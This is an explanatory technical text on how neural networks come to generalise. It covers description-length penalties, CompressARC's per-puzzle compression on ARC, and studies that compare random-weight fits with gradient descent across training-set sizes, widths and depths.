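A standard network might miss the rule because gradient descent searches badly, or because the rule does not have the lowest loss. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) tested the second possibility in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*. They built a small LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, by hand so that it counts a's and b's exactly, and trained another on 1,000 strings, the longest with 21 a's. The trained network first failed at 73 a's, while the hand-built one passed every test, up to 1,500.

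They then measured the loss for networks with weights close to those of the perfect network. The perfect network was not at a minimum of the standard loss, so training would not settle there. Adding a penalty on the sizes of the weights (L1) or their squares (L2, the basis of weight decay) did not change this. The perfect network was at a minimum when the penalty was description length.

One reason is that a weight's size does not measure how many bits it takes to write down. The L2 penalty is 1 for a weight of 1 and only 0.17 for a weight of 0.413, although 0.413 takes 34 more bits.

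A second reason is that standard loss rewards a network for fitting chance features of the sample. In the training language, each string stops growing with probability 0.3 at every step. Suppose that in a sample of 950 strings, growth happened to stop at 31% of steps, and that one weight sets this probability. Changing the weight from 3/10 to 31/100 shortens the code for the data by about 1 bit, which lowers the standard loss. But it also makes the weight 12 bits longer to encode, so the total description length increases.

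Exact counting can also require large weights. An LSTM keeps its count using gates, which multiply the memory by a number between 0 and 1. A gate of 0.99 reduces a stored number to 48% of its value after 73 steps. Moving a gate closer to 1 takes larger weights, which L1 and L2 regularisation penalise. Strings with more than 21 a's make up only 0.04% of the language, so a slightly leaky counter adds little to the training loss.

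The result also holds for grammars that need more than counting, and for training by gradient descent as well as genetic search. Only a description-length penalty consistently preserved perfect networks or made them smaller. With L1, L2 or no penalty, further training moved the networks away from the perfect solution and made them less accurate. These experiments were limited to small networks and languages whose rules are known in advance. A description-length penalty can make the correct solution a minimum, but the loss surface around it is so jagged that finding it from scratch is still slow.

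### Compressing one puzzle at a time

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, such as "move every object one cell to the right", and one more input grid. The solver must produce the exact output for that last grid, usually within two guesses.

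In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) built CompressARC, a network with 76,000 weights that starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. A few grids can justify a rule because each one holds far more information than a yes-or-no label. *MADIL* (2025), which applies description length to ARC differently, counts log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, for each cell with ten possible colours. Listing seven known grids of 10 by 10 cells therefore takes about 2,325 bits.

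CompressARC looks for a shorter description, in the form of a program that draws random numbers and turns them into the whole puzzle.

1. The program starts with a set of random numbers, z, drawn from a standard bell curve. They cost nothing, because they carry no information about the puzzle.
2. Training can give each number a different average and spread, at a cost that grows with the difference from the standard curve. Moving the average from 0 to 2 and narrowing the spread from 1 to 0.1 costs 5.5 bits. This cost is the KL divergence between the two curves.
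3. The network turns z into a probability for each colour in every cell, including the cells of the missing grid.
4. Each known cell costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability of its true colour. The missing cells cost nothing, whatever the network puts there.
5. Gradient descent reduces the sum of the two costs by adjusting the averages, the spreads and the network's weights. Liao and Gu used 2,000 steps.
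6. The answer is whatever the network then produces for the missing grid.

This approximates description length. Liao and Gu count the errors in step 4 more heavily than strict bit-counting would, which they found works well. The loss also leaves out the network's weights, which would take 2.4 million bits at 32 bits each, about a thousand times as many as the example puzzle.

The design of the network makes it hard to store the puzzle in those free weights. Swapping two colours in z, reordering its examples or rotating it makes the same change to the output, so by default the network treats red and blue alike. Any such difference has to come from z, where it adds to the bit count.

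In one puzzle, light blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and each box's colour depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 steps the network drew the lines in the right places, and by 350 it had matched colours to directions. At the end, only four of the 18 blocks of numbers in z carried information. They included the positions of the lines and a table linking colours to directions. In some repeat runs, one of these four blocks also fell to zero, and the network then usually failed to find the answer.

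CompressARC solved 20% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set and 34.75% of those in the training set, taking about 20 minutes for each on one graphics card. An ordinary image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75%. The two systems also have different architectures, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the objective.

Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to help design the layers, which include operations for shifting a grid by one cell and for extending a colour along a row. CompressARC extends patterns well over short distances but poorly over long ones, which Liao and Gu attribute to its layers. A brute-force search through hand-written rules, with no learning, has solved 40% of a different, private set of ARC puzzles.

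### Where scores on the puzzles stand in late 2026

Systems with extensive prior training now solve nearly all of these puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the foundation that runs the benchmark, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, and 95.8% on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize reports a score of about 4% for CompressARC on the harder set.

The foundation also runs a contest in which systems work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In this entry, several copies of a pretrained language model write and test programs for a puzzle, and a further step revises the proposed answers. Like Schmidhuber's search,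 the entry looks for a program that reproduces the examples, but its candidates come from a pretrained model instead of a blind listing.

Systems trained only on ARC-style puzzles do better than CompressARC but learn from many puzzles at once. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on all the available puzzles, including the unsolved ones with their answers hidden. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) uses small networks that repeatedly refine an answer.

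| System | Learns from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | One puzzle | 20% | About 4% |
| Vakde's transformer | ARC puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| Simpler Tiny Recursive Models | ARC and similar puzzles | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6.2 | A large body of other data | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small gaps mean little. Faisal also reports 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard for a model with 76 million weights trained from scratch. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, compared two architectures on ARC-AGI-1 and found that more training on each test puzzle improved both at every level of prior training. One remained competitive with no prior training, while the other depended on it much more.

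Searching for a short description can be faster than it is in CompressARC. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It evolves programs to compress each puzzle, guided by hand-built pattern detectors, and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time each. Combined with the leading neural system from the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

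## Does the preference come from the architecture or from gradient descent?

A network's preference for simple functions could come from its architecture, from gradient descent, or from both. The architecture shapes the prior over functions, and gradient descent may favour some functions that fit the training data perfectly over others.

Guess and check separates the two causes. It repeatedly draws random weights for the network until the network gets every training example right. Since it uses no gradients, any preference it has comes from the architecture and the distribution the weights are drawn from. If gradient descent gives better results with the same network, examples and distribution, the improvement comes from gradient descent itself.

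The single unit with two inputs, whose prior we worked out above, shows how the methods can differ. Suppose its only training example is 01, labelled 1. Three functions with a non-zero prior fit this example.

| Function | Guess and check | Gradient descent, stopped at the first fit | Gradient descent, continued for very long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is either input 1? | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Copy the second input | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
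| Is only the second input 1? | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |

The first input is 0 in this example, so gradient descent changes only the second weight. If that weight starts below zero and training stops as soon as it passes zero, it ends up tiny, and a negative first weight outweighs it on the input 11. With a loss such as cross-entropy, longer training keeps raising the second weight until it outweighs the first. "Do the inputs differ?" also fits the example, but the architecture gives it a prior probability of 0, so no method can find it.

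### The volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the volume. If it is true, guess and check (drawing random weights until some fit the data) will usually find a network that generalises well, and gradient descent needs no special preference to do the same.

Some researchers use the name for a different claim. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, define it as the idea that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of regions of weight space mainly determine which networks gradient descent produces. This could be true even if the networks in most of the volume generalised badly, in which case trained networks would generalise badly too.

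### Does gradient descent sample from the prior?

In 2021, the evidence favoured the architecture. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared gradient descent with Bayesian sampling, which picks each perfect fit with a probability proportional to its prior probability. Guess and check samples this way, but it would take far too long on their 10,000 training images, so they used a Gaussian process, which gives the distribution of outputs for infinitely wide networks.

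Mingard and colleagues trained a fully connected network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units. After each run, they recorded its answers on the same 100 test images. They treated each list of 100 answers as a function, which gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results of both Bayesian sampling and stochastic gradient descent. The two methods' probabilities for a function usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The average test error was 1.61% for Bayesian sampling and 1.88% for stochastic gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the prior is the main source of inductive bias, and that the optimiser and its settings make smaller, "second order" differences.

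This evidence is strong for large training sets but weaker for small ones. The agreement became much tighter as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. On a set of 301 radar measurements, gradient descent with the Adam optimiser had an error of 4.59%, compared with 5.41% for Bayesian sampling. The Gaussian process is also an approximation for networks of ordinary width.

### Random fits on 32 images or fewer

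In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used guess and check to train LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. They gave it 2 to 32 examples from which to learn to distinguish two classes of pictures. The network was large enough to fit the training examples while getting all 10,000 test pictures wrong. Even so, they reported that guess and check reached a test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent.

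The training sets had to be tiny because the number of random draws needed to find a fit grows exponentially with the number of examples. If every labelling were equally likely, a random network would fit 32 examples about once in 4 billion draws with two classes, and once in 10³² draws with ten. For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used other methods without gradients, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping improvements. The results were similar, but these methods do not sample fitting networks in proportion to the volume they occupy in weight space, so they do not test the hypothesis directly.

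Chiang and colleagues also restricted the comparison to networks with similar training loss. They normalised the loss first, because scaling up a ReLU network's weights can lower it without changing any classification. With two classes, if the correct class's logit leads by 1, the cross-entropy loss is 0.31, and multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 reduces it to 0.00005.

The slides for a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, acknowledge that stochastic gradient descent would do much better if networks were not grouped by loss, because most random fits have a higher loss. The result therefore shows that random and trained networks generalise similarly at the same loss, but not that a typical random fit is as good as a typical trained network, which the volume hypothesis requires.

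### Poor starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with the trained networks in this comparison. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, an unusually wide range for a network of this kind. Large weights give large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly, and gradient descent nearly stops.

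With two-class cross-entropy, each training example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the correct class's logit minus the other class's. This factor is 0.27 when m is 1 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when m is 20. Once m is large for every example, training does little to move the boundary between the classes, even though the boundary may still pass very close to some examples.

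Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, producing 2,000 fitted LeNets for each method and each kind of starting weights. They compared average test accuracy without grouping networks by loss.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

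Kaiming initialisation, the standard method, scales the weights to the size of each layer so that signals neither grow nor shrink much as they pass through the network. This scaling makes no difference to guess and check, because multiplying all the weights of a layer in a ReLU network by the same positive number scales the outputs but leaves the classification unchanged.

Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from random networks that already fitted all the training images. Further training improved test accuracy in almost every case, and the final networks were about as good as those trained from ordinary starting weights. In this experiment, gradient descent therefore moved from typical fits to ones that generalise better but occupy only a small part of the space of perfect fits.

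Much of the accuracy above chance still came from the architecture. Random fits scored about 33 points above the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two digits, and gradient descent added another 13 or 14. These were easy tasks with two classes and at most 32 training images, so they don't show what happens with more data.

### Counting the solutions for larger datasets

In physics, entropy is the logarithm of the number of arrangements of a system that have a given energy. Physicists often need to know it even when there are too many arrangements to list. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to networks with much larger training sets. They treated the weights as moving particles and used molecular dynamics, a method for simulating atoms, to estimate the volume of weight space at each combination of training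 loss and test performance.

The version published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026 covers four machine learning tasks. At low training loss, networks from the largest volumes generally did better on test data than networks trained in the usual way. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one case it disappeared when the network was wide enough. So on these tasks a typical random fit was at least as good as a trained network, which is the opposite of Peleg and Hein's result.

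Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of training data explained the conflict. They tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, split equally among ten classes, from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes).

Pakman and colleagues studied networks in which every weight was either −1 or 1. The base network has 75,958 weights, so there are 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible networks. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk through the possible networks, to estimate how many of these classify all the training images correctly and also reach a given test accuracy.

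1. Start with a random network, and set the estimated count for every pair of training and test accuracies to 1.
2. Flip a few weights at random, usually three to nine, and measure the new network's accuracy on the training and test images.
3. If the new pair of accuracies has a lower estimated count than the current pair, accept the change. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the current estimate divided by the new one.
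4. Multiply the estimate for the pair where the walk now stands by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and record the visit.
5. When the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, clear the record of visits, replace f with its square root and continue.
6. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

To see why this works, suppose there are 16 networks, 15 with an accuracy of 60% and one with 90%. A walk that accepted every change would spend 15/16 of its time at 60%. If the estimates are in the correct ratio of 15 to 1, the walk always accepts a move to 90% but accepts only one in 15 moves away from it, so it spends equal time at both accuracies. Multiplying by f corrects wrong estimates because it makes the walk less likely to move to accuracies it visits too often.

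To save time, Pakman and colleagues looked only at networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies within a limited range. They ran several walks on overlapping ranges, and the walks occasionally exchanged networks. The longest calculation took 645 hours, with nearly 970 million steps per walk.

Among the networks with no training errors, the number at each test accuracy peaked at one value and fell steeply on either side. Guess and check would almost always find a network close to that peak, so they used the peak value as the accuracy of a random fit. For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, which keeps a continuous copy of each weight for gradient descent to adjust and uses only its sign in the network.

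On MNIST, random fits of the base network reached 28.5% accuracy with 30 training images, 66.6% with 300 and 75.0% with 600. Gradient descent on the whole training set reached 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5%, so its lead fell from 30.2 percentage points to 16.6 and then 13.5. The table gives the lead over random fits in percentage points for each network, with 30, 300 and 600 training images in that order. The deeper network has an extra convolutional layer, and the wider one has twice as many hidden units in its fully connected part.

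| Images | Network | Gradient descent on all images at once | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST | Wider | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

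All 12 leads shrank between 30 and 300 images, but four grew again between 300 and 600. The largest increase, from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper network on MNIST, is no bigger than the variation between training runs (±5.8 points at 300 images and ±4.3 at 600).

The trend also depends on how we measure the advantage. With 30 MNIST images, random fits of the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as networks trained on all the images at once. With 600 images, they made 2.2 times as many. The lead in percentage points shrank partly because both error rates fell. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

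Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, because the networks that fit the training data perfectly then differ widely in how well they generalise. With more data, these networks vary less in accuracy and come closer to the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent. This helps reconcile the conflicting results, but it does not prove that gradient descent's advantage disappears on larger datasets, since gradient descent was still ahead in every case at 600 images.

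The binary weights also limit the comparison. Gradient descent can adjust an ordinary network's boundary by tiny amounts, but a weight restricted to −1 and 1 can only switch between those two values. Pakman and colleagues chose binary networks to make the counting possible, and note that typical networks differ.

### Why a random fit can generalise

A random fit generalises if guess and check finds the intended rule, or something close to it, before it finds a bad function that fits by luck. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, turned this into a guarantee. Let p be the probability that random weights compute exactly the target function. With probability at least 1 − δ, the network found by guess and check has an error below ε if the number of examples is larger than

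(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

The main idea of the proof takes three steps.

1. Guess and check needs about 1/p draws on average to find the target, so it stops after about that many at most.
2. A function with an error of at least ε fits N random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᴺ.
3. The chance that any of the roughly 1/p candidates is bad and still fits is therefore at most about (1 − ε)ᴺ / p, which is small once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε.

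For an error below 10% with 95% probability, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Probability that random weights compute the target | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 180 |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 319 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 804 |

The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically as the target becomes less likely, so each halving of its probability p adds about seven. But at these settings the guarantee needs about 118 examples even for a target that comes up in nearly half of all draws, so it doesn't cover training sets of 16 images, where Peleg and Hein measured the largest differences.

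To apply the formula to a network, we need to know how likely the target is. Buzaglo and colleagues assume that some narrow network computes the target, and that each weight takes one of a fixed set of values that includes 0. A wide network then computes the same function if a few of its units match those of the narrow one and the rest have output weights of 0. The input weights of these remaining units can take any of the allowed values, so many settings of the weights give the same function.

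For example, suppose a wide network has 10 inputs and 100 hidden units, and the target needs only two hidden units. The network has 1,100 weights, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1. Matching the two useful units fixes 20 input weights, and all 100 output weights must also have the right value. The other 980 weights can take any of the three values, so p is at least 3⁻¹²⁰ and about 1,430 examples are enough. A standard bound that counts every weight would require about 12,100.

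Such a narrow network may not exist for real targets. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that, to account for the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet18, a common image network, their formula would need a narrow network with an eighth as many channels in each layer, or about 241,000 weights. They could not check whether that network exists. The proof also does not cover the networks that Pakman and colleagues studied, whose weights cannot be 0.

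*Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Berchenko, 2024) makes a similar argument for random logical formulas built from "and" and "or" gates. If a function of n bits needs L gates, guess and check finds a matching formula after at most about 4(8n)ᴸ attempts on average. "The last two bits differ" needs three gates, so with 15-bit inputs the bound is about 6.9 million attempts. By the same steps as above, 194 random examples out of 32,768 possible inputs are enough for a 99% chance of finding a formula that is right on more than 90% of inputs.

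Berchenko concludes that the optimiser affects training but does not drive simplicity bias. The theorem partly supports this by showing that generalisation is possible without an optimiser. It does not rule out that gradient descent also helps, and Peleg and Hein's results show that it can help a lot. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) also proves, for a simplified type of network called matrix factorisation, that guess and check does worse than gradient descent when the network is wide.

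Another of Berchenko's theorems covers deep networks trained on fewer examples than input dimensions. If the examples are at right angles to one another and the early layers act almost linearly, a random fit gives a new input the label of one of the training examples, most probably a similar one. Such a fit behaves like the learner in the first section that answers by resemblance, so it can get unseen inputs right without having found a rule. The theorem also makes other strong assumptions about the network, so it describes a possible mechanism, not what random fits do in general.

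### Do trained networks remember their starting weights?

If gradient descent only moves the starting weights to nearby weights that fit the data, much of the prior should survive training. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested whether one property of the starting weights, their overall scale, still affects the trained network. They trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR10 from 25 starting scales, with ten runs for each.

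| Training method | Gap in test accuracy between the best and worst scales |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, low learning rate | 26.5 points |
| The same for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 | Almost unchanged |
| Adam, low learning rate | 4.3 points |
| Stochastic gradient descent, standard recipe | 0.0 points |

When trained with a low learning rate (small training steps), networks with the smallest starting weights reached 85.0% accuracy on test images and those with the largest reached 58.6%, although all of them fitted more than 99.5% of the training images. The standard recipe, which uses a higher learning rate, weight decay and altered copies of the training images, reached 94.2% regardless of the scale of the starting weights.

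The earlier network with two weights, a and b, which copies its input when ab = 1, shows how the final weights can depend on the initial ones. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant. Starting from a = 3 and b = 1 leads to about 2.85 and 0.35, while starting from 0.3 and 0.1 leads to about 1.02 and 0.98. Adding weight decay steadily shrinks a² − b², so both runs end up near a = b = 1.

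The amount of forgetting depends on weight decay strength multiplied by the total size of the steps. In the experiments, the gap between scales was still 17.4 points when this product was 0.94, and it fell below one point at 4.7. Das and colleagues argue that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from these training effects, not from the initial prior.

The prior of a ReLU network barely depends on the scale of its starting weights, so the 26.5-point gap comes mainly from differences in how gradient descent behaves from different starting points. All these runs used the same architecture, so a recipe that removes the gap could still depend heavily on it. They also trained on the full CIFAR10, so we can't infer from them how much a network forgets when it trains on a few dozen examples.

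## How do width and depth change the outcome?

Widening a network's layers and adding more layers both increase its number of weights, but they have different effects when the training set is very small. These effects also differ between gradient descent and guess and check.

### Wider and deeper networks on 32 images or fewer

Peleg and Hein tested three kinds of network: LeNet, a fully connected network with five layers, and a small residual network. The task was to tell two classes apart, such as the digits 0 and 7 or photographs of birds and ships, given at most 32 digits or 24 photographs as training data. For every combination of network and training set size, they used gradient descent to find 100 sets of weights that fit the training data perfectly, and guess and check to find another 100. They repeated this with four training sets and used no weight decay.

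The width experiments scaled all the hidden layers of a network together. For digits, the narrowest LeNet had 269 weights and the widest had 43,746, and even the narrowest could fit every training set. Gradient descent reached higher test accuracy as the networks grew wider. The accuracy of random fits hardly changed, apart from a slight rise among the narrower LeNets on photographs, and the share of random draws that fitted the training images stayed the same.

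Peleg and Hein varied depth by starting with a five-layer LeNet of 4,753 weights and repeatedly removing its largest layer, until two layers and 198 weights remained. Random fits were always less accurate in the deeper networks. Gradient descent reached about the same accuracy at every depth on an easy pair such as the digits 0 and 7, but did worse with more layers on harder pairs, such as 3 and 5 or two classes of photographs. The number of weights is unlikely to be the cause, since adding many more by widening the network did not reduce accuracy.

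Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, because depth affected gradient descent and random fits similarly. They attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent, since random fits did not share it. Both trends also appeared with 128 images of the digits 0 and 7. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, because deep networks do well when data are plentiful. They suspect the same is true of random fits, but testing this with guess and check would take too long.

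In another test, Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest LeNet on 400 images. It still fitted all of them and now generalised well. The same weights would also fit any smaller subset of those images, so a narrow network has good solutions that gradient descent does not find when trained on only a few examples. They ask whether a different optimiser could find these solutions, which would make very large networks less necessary.

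### The margin to the decision boundary

Peleg and Hein link the benefit of width to the margin, the distance from a training example to the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. Suppose each input is a single number, with a "no" example at 0 and a "yes" example at 4, and the network answers "yes" when its output is above zero.

| Function | Boundary | Outputs at 0 and 4 | Margins at 0 and 4 |
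|---|---|---|---|
| 2x − 1 | 0.5 | −1 and 7 | 0.5 and 3.5 |
| 2x − 4 | 2 | −4 and 4 | 2 and 2 |
| 20x − 40 | 2 | −40 and 40 | 2 and 2 |

All three functions fit both examples, but 2x − 1 gives the wrong answer for a new "no" example at 1. Multiplying a function by 10 lowers the loss but doesn't change the margin, which is the size of the output divided by the slope.

Gradient descent with cross-entropy loss tends to move the boundary away from the closest example. With the function 2x − 1, the scaling factor 1/(1 + eᵐ) from the previous section is 0.27 for the example at 0 and 0.0009 for the example at 4, so the closer example has about 300 times as much influence. Peleg and Hein cite a proof by Soudry and colleagues (2018) that, when a single weighted sum can separate the classes, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest margin. Guess and check stops at the first fit, even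 if the boundary is very close to an example.

The slope of a real network varies from input to input, so Peleg and Hein divided each output by the steepest slope they found on any training or test image. This estimates the margin but does not guarantee that distance. Margins grew strongly with width under gradient descent but only slightly in random fits, and they shrank with depth under both methods. These patterns broadly match the accuracy results, but Peleg and Hein did not vary the margin on its own, and they do not explain why wider networks reach larger margins.

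The measurement also resolves a disagreement with Chiang and colleagues, who reported that random fits improve with width. They normalised the loss by dividing each output by the product of the layers' weight norms, but a layer's norm can grow with width even when its slope doesn't. For example, a layer that passes on 100 signals unchanged has a norm of 10 but a slope of 1. When Peleg and Hein used slopes instead, random fits with similar loss became less accurate as width grew. They based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which doesn't need normalising.

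### Rebuilding a table from a few measurements

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander and colleagues proved how width and depth affect random fits in a simpler problem. The learner must reconstruct an unknown table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of all the entries. Many tables fit the measurements, but the correct one has low rank. A table has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row, and rank two if they are all weighted sums of the same two rows.

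If a two-by-two table has 1 and 2 in its first row and 3 at the start of its second, the last entry could be anything, but if the table has rank one, that entry must be 6. The main experiments used five-by-five tables and gave the learner 15 measurements. A general table of this size has 25 free numbers, so 15 measurements leave it undetermined, but a rank-one table has only nine free numbers.

The network is a matrix factorisation, which multiplies several tables of weights to produce its answer. Depth is the number of tables, and width is the size of the inner ones. A random fit only has to match the measurements to within a set tolerance.

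As the width grows, random fits lose their advantage over a single random draw that ignores the measurements. With one hidden unit, the product always has rank one, so three entries of a two-by-two table determine the fourth. A wider network adds up many such products, which weakens the connection between entries. In the limit, the entries are independent draws from a bell curve, so the measurements give no information about the rest of the table. When the weights are drawn from a bell curve, this advantage shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width.

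For two layers with no activation function, an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues guarantees that gradient descent reaches a low error at any width. The theorem requires small steps, very small starting weights, and measurements that approximately preserve the size of every low-rank table. Together, the two theorems give the first formal proof that guess and check can generalise worse than gradient descent.

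Depth has the opposite effect on random fits. A random weight matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply from layer to layer. If each layer stretches one direction 1.5 times as much as another, ten layers stretch it 58 times as much. The product of many random matrices is therefore close to rank one. If the target also has rank one, nearly every deep network that fits the measurements is close to the target, and the probability of a bad random fit shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the depth.

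The two theorems have different assumptions.

- The width theorem covers activation functions that are symmetric about zero, such as tanh or none at all, but not ReLU. The tolerance stays fixed as the width grows, so a much stricter tolerance might still lead to good fits at a given width.
- The depth theorem covers only networks with no activation function and targets of rank one. It also rescales every product to the same overall size.

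Both contain unknown constants, so they give useful guarantees only when the network is wide or deep enough.

In the experiments, the accuracy of random fits fell to chance as width grew and approached that of gradient descent as depth grew to ten layers. The depth result also held without rescaling. Both trends appeared with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them. The theorems do not cover leaky ReLU, and gradient descent did less well with it. With a rank-two target and 22 measurements, gradient descent became less accurate in the deeper networks, where it produced tables with a lower effective rank than the target.

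### Where the studies disagree

Pakman and colleagues counted the fits of networks whose weights are all −1 or 1. They also varied width and depth. The table gives the change in test accuracy from their base network, in percentage points, for two kinds of image and three training set sizes. The gradient descent figures are for training on all the images at once.

| | Peleg and Hein | Alexander and colleagues | Pakman and colleagues |
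|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Two classes, up to 32 images | Rank-one table, 15 measurements | Ten classes, 30 to 600 images |
| Random fits, wider | Almost no change | Fall to chance | −0.1 to +2.4 |
| Random fits, deeper | Worse | Close to perfect | −2.1 to +3.9 |
| Gradient descent, wider | Better | Good throughout | +0.5 to +3.2 |
| Gradient descent, deeper | Same or worse | Good throughout | −5.4 to −3.0 |

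The two image studies agree about gradient descent but disagree about random fits. With gradient descent, the wider network did better than the base network and the deeper one did worse in all six of Pakman and colleagues' comparisons. The same was true when they trained on small batches.

Differences between the tasks can explain why width ruins random fits for tables but not for pictures. Each column of the table is the network's response to an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and these inputs are at right angles to one another. In a very wide network without ReLU, the response to one input carries no information about the response to another. New pictures resemble the training pictures, and even an infinitely wide random network tends to give similar pictures similar answers.

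The effect of depth probably depends on how well the architecture suits the target. Products of many random weight matrices are close to rank one, which matches a rank-one table but may not suit the task of classifying birds and ships. Rescaling is a less likely explanation, because scaling a ReLU network's output up or down does not change its classifications.

Pakman and colleagues added one convolutional layer with 324 weights, while Peleg and Hein compared networks with two to five layers. On handwritten digits, the extra layer raised the accuracy of random fits by 3.9 points with 300 images and lowered it by 2.1 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues think such differences depend on the particular networks and datasets.

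*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Ge Zhang, 2022) estimated the volume of weight space for a small fully connected network that separated points on a spiral. Typical fits had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with depth.

### Why deep networks favour low rank

Gradient descent also favours low-rank solutions, more strongly in deeper networks. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, trained networks without activation functions to complete a 100-by-100 table from some of its entries. The table had rank 5 or 10, and the networks were wide enough to produce any rank. Networks with three or four layers were much more accurate than those with two when few entries were known, but all of them did well with more entries.

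We can write any table as a sum of rank-one tables, each with a strength called a singular value. The table's rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Arora and colleagues derived how fast each singular value changes during training.

1. Starting from small weights that are balanced across the layers, a singular value σ is the product of N equal factors, one from each of the N layers.
2. The gradient for each factor is proportional to the product of the others, which is σ^(1 − 1/N).
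3. When all N factors move, σ therefore changes at a rate of N × σ^(2 − 2/N) × g, where g measures how strongly the loss favours a larger σ.

For two singular values of 0.1 and 0.01 with the same g, the formula gives the following difference in speed.

| Layers | Growth of the larger value compared with the smaller |
|---|---|
| 1 | Same speed |
| 2 | 10 times faster |
| 3 | 22 times faster |
| 4 | 32 times faster |

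The few largest values can therefore fit the data while the others are still close to zero. Smaller starting weights strengthened this tendency in two-layer networks, but Arora and colleagues think these networks might need far smaller starting weights than usual to match deeper ones.

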